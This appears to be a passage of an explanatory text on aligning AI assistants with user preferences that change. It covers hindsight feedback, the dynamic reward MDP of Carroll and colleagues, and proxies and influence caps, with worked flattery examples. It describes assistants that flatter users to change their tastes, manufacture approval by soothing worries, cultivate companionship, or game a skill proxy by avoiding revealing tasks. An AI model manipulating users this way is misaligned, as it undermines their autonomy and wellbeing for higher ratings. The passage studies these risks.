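Hindsight feedback is also limited to what the simulation shows. In one failure, a user wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant mentioned one suitable model at $950 but left out another at $770. The purchase met the requirement, so the user had no reason to give a low rating, although the true utility was only 0.81.

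Hindsight simulation still fits a bandit because each shopping trip is a separate round. The reward arrives later, but one purchase doesn't affect the next user. The method also assumes the user's preferences stay the same throughout.

### When preferences themselves change

Later judgements are a less reliable guide if the assistant has changed what the person wants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports evidence that assistants that sought a relationship with users led them to see AI as a friend instead of a tool and increased their demand for AI companionship. These assistants appealed most in single interactions, which is when developers usually collect preferences.

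Changing the flattery example shows why planning ahead may not help. Suppose users at first rate flattery 0.6 and a plain answer 0.7. Each flattering answer has a 10 per cent chance of giving the user a lasting taste for flattery, after which they rate flattery 0.95 and plain answers 0.3. Always answering plainly is still worth 14, but always flattering is now worth about 16.6. The planner therefore flatters the user until their taste changes, whereas the bandit answers plainly.

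Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model for such cases, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP). It consists of

- a set of world states $s$;
- a set of the person's possible cognitive states $\theta$, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions $a$;
- a transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, through which an action can change both the world and the person;
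- a reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for each $\theta$.

Unlike the developer in the earlier POMDP, the AI system here knows the person's reward functions and how they change, but different versions of the person may score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The designer must then decide which version's scores to add up.

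They compare eight ways to do so. The last two columns of the table show how each applies to the flattery example over a long series of answers. In this example, the plain answer counts as inaction and the user's change counts as a change in $\theta$.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best answer if flattery harms the user | Best answer if flattery changes the user's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
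| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Plain | Flattering |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Plain | Flattering |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Flattering | Plain |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have been without the AI's influence | Flattering | Plain |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Plain | Plain |
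| Myopic reward | The user at this moment, for the next answer only | Flattering | Plain |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Flattering | Plain |

The initial-reward objective favours flattery in the harmful case because the original user would score flattery 0.9 every time, regardless of the damage. ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) also allows flattery because the original user prefers it and the changed user scores everything 0.3, so neither objects. If the designer records the damage as part of the world state $s$ instead of $\theta$, both objectives favour the plain answer. The designer therefore has to decide whether a change in someone is an injury or a new point of view before applying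 either objective.

Only the constrained objective favours the plain answer in both cases, but it is too cautious. If the flatterer were instead a demanding teacher, whose explanations rate 0.6 until students learn to appreciate them and 0.95 afterwards, the numbers would be the same as in the taste case. The constrained objective would therefore rule out the teaching, as would the initial-reward, natural-shifts, myopic and ParetoUD objectives. The objectives that allow the teaching also allow flattery that changes tastes. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constrained objective allowed no policy except inaction.

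Carroll and colleagues show that planning over a longer horizon can make more kinds of influence possible and give slow ones time to raise total reward, but it can also make the system account for long-term downsides. For problems with two reward functions and deterministic transitions, they prove that if influence leads permanently to a higher average reward than the system could earn without it, then with a long enough horizon, real-time reward favours influence. This is because influencing someone reduces reward once, while the gain continues at every later step. If the loss is 10 and the gain is 0.25 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 40 steps.

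### Whether earlier or later preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier request and her later one.

The case for following her earlier preference is that she committed to it deliberately, before the assistant had much chance to influence her. But people also learn from experience, and an assistant that always enforces earlier preferences can prevent them from changing their minds. The earlier preference may also have come from manipulation. If someone already believes a conspiracy theory when the system learns their preferences, optimizing the initial-reward objective keeps them believing it.

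Serving a person's earlier preferences can even make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and to remain one.

The argument for using people's later preferences is that people are usually better judges of an experience after having it, which is also the reason for collecting feedback in hindsight. But the assistant can create the approval that then justifies its actions. If it soothes Alice's worries about her health until she is happy with fast food, she may be sincerely satisfied, even though she would have been horrified by that outcome at the start.

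Including $\theta$ in a planner's state doesn't avoid this choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the reward for each step must still come from some version of the person. The obvious option is the current version, but that gives the real-time objective, with the incentives described above.

The teacher probably differs from the flatterer in how each changes people's minds, for example by giving reasons rather than exploiting a weakness. The model's reward functions score actions and world states, not changes from one set of preferences to another, so they can't express this difference directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding people's preferences about their own preferences, but someone would still have to decide which of those deserve respect. The group remains cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing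 preferences.

### Tracking preferences that drift

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that changing preferences are an open problem in RLHF, and that assistants which aim at a user's current inferred preferences don't allow for change in the user or in society. A bandit can follow such changes by discarding old labels. Suppose it estimates an approval rate near one half from the latest $w$ labels, while the true rate moves by $\delta$ per label. The random error is about $1/(2\sqrt w)$, and the estimate lags behind the true rate by about $\delta w/2$. The sum is smallest at

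$$w = (2\delta)^{-2/3}.$$

If the rate moves by 0.1 over 10,000 labels, the best window is about 1,400 labels and the total error is about 0.02. If the rate drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. The developer also has to keep buying labels as long as preferences change.

This method assumes that preferences drift for reasons unrelated to the assistant's answers. In the harmful flattery case, the bandit would track the fall in approval accurately but still flatter, because flattery never gets a lower rating than a plain answer.

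### Waiting for later ratings or predicting them

A developer can also ask for ratings later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends this, arguing that feedback collected during an interaction trains models for immediate approval. A bandit can use later ratings if it treats each user as one round, in which it assigns the user a policy, waits, and takes the user's later approval as the reward. This captures even permanent changes in the user, as long as users don't influence one another, but gives only one data point per user.

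In the harmful flattery case, a flattered user approves of the twentieth answer with probability 0.38, compared with 0.70 for a user who got plain answers. About 35 users in each group would usually be enough to detect this difference, but every user would have to stay for all twenty answers. If the chance of harm per answer is 3 per cent instead of 10, the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.70, and each group needs about 850 users.

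Dropout can hide the harm. By the twentieth answer, about 86 per cent of flattered users have moved to the worse state. If everyone in that state leaves, the remaining users still rate flattery 0.9.

An early proxy shortens the wait by predicting the later outcome from something the developer can measure sooner. After five flattering answers, average approval so far is still 0.79, compared with 0.70 for plain answers, but 41 per cent of users have already moved. A developer who can detect this and knows that future answers are worth 14 to an unmoved user and 6 to a moved one can calculate the total value of each approach. Flattering five times and then answering plainly is worth 11.9, compared with 14 for plain answers throughout.

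The developer needs an earlier long-term study to get the values 14 and 6, and those values must still hold for the new model. The proxy must also capture every way that answers affect the outcome. If flattery harms users in a way the proxy doesn't capture, the prediction will be too favourable.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes using measurements of users over time, such as signs that they are losing skills, as training rewards or constraints. Training on a proxy can break its connection with the outcome it is meant to measure. For example, a model rewarded when users appear skilled might learn to avoid tasks that reveal what they can no longer do.

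### Planning with a model of the user

Full planning needs an estimate of how each kind of answer changes each kind of user. In the harmful flattery case, the developer has to find out whether the chance of harm is above 2.6 per cent. If the true chance is 10 per cent, observing the effects of about 60 flattering answers will usually be enough to tell. If it is 4 per cent, the developer needs about 1,200. With 10 kinds of answer and 20 user states, there are 200 effects to estimate, which would require 240,000 observations at 1,200 each.

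The developer can't see the user's state directly either. If a user approves of plain answers 70 per cent of the time before the change and 30 per cent afterwards, the developer needs about nine ratings to tell with 95 per cent confidence which state the user is in. Collecting the data can also expose people to the harm the developer wants to avoid. Using simulated users avoids this, but the quality of the plan then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

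Training over long conversations is also technically difficult. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting influence instead of seeking the best outcome. Its rule compares how a person's preferences develop under the AI system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, then caps both the change in a single step and the total change. Suppose a developer measures the change as the share of users whose state has moved, and caps the total at 20 per cent. In the flattery example, that cap would allow two flattering answers per user, which move 19 per cent of users, but not a third, which would raise the share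 to 27 per cent.

The developer doesn't need to know how good or bad each new state is, but still has to measure preferences and estimate what would have happened under the baseline. The choice of baseline is also a value judgement. If the baseline is minimal intervention, the cap would stop the demanding teacher as well as the flatterer. *Constructive Alignment* therefore suggests that an educational system might use a human tutor as its baseline, so that it would be allowed to change students about as much as a tutor does.
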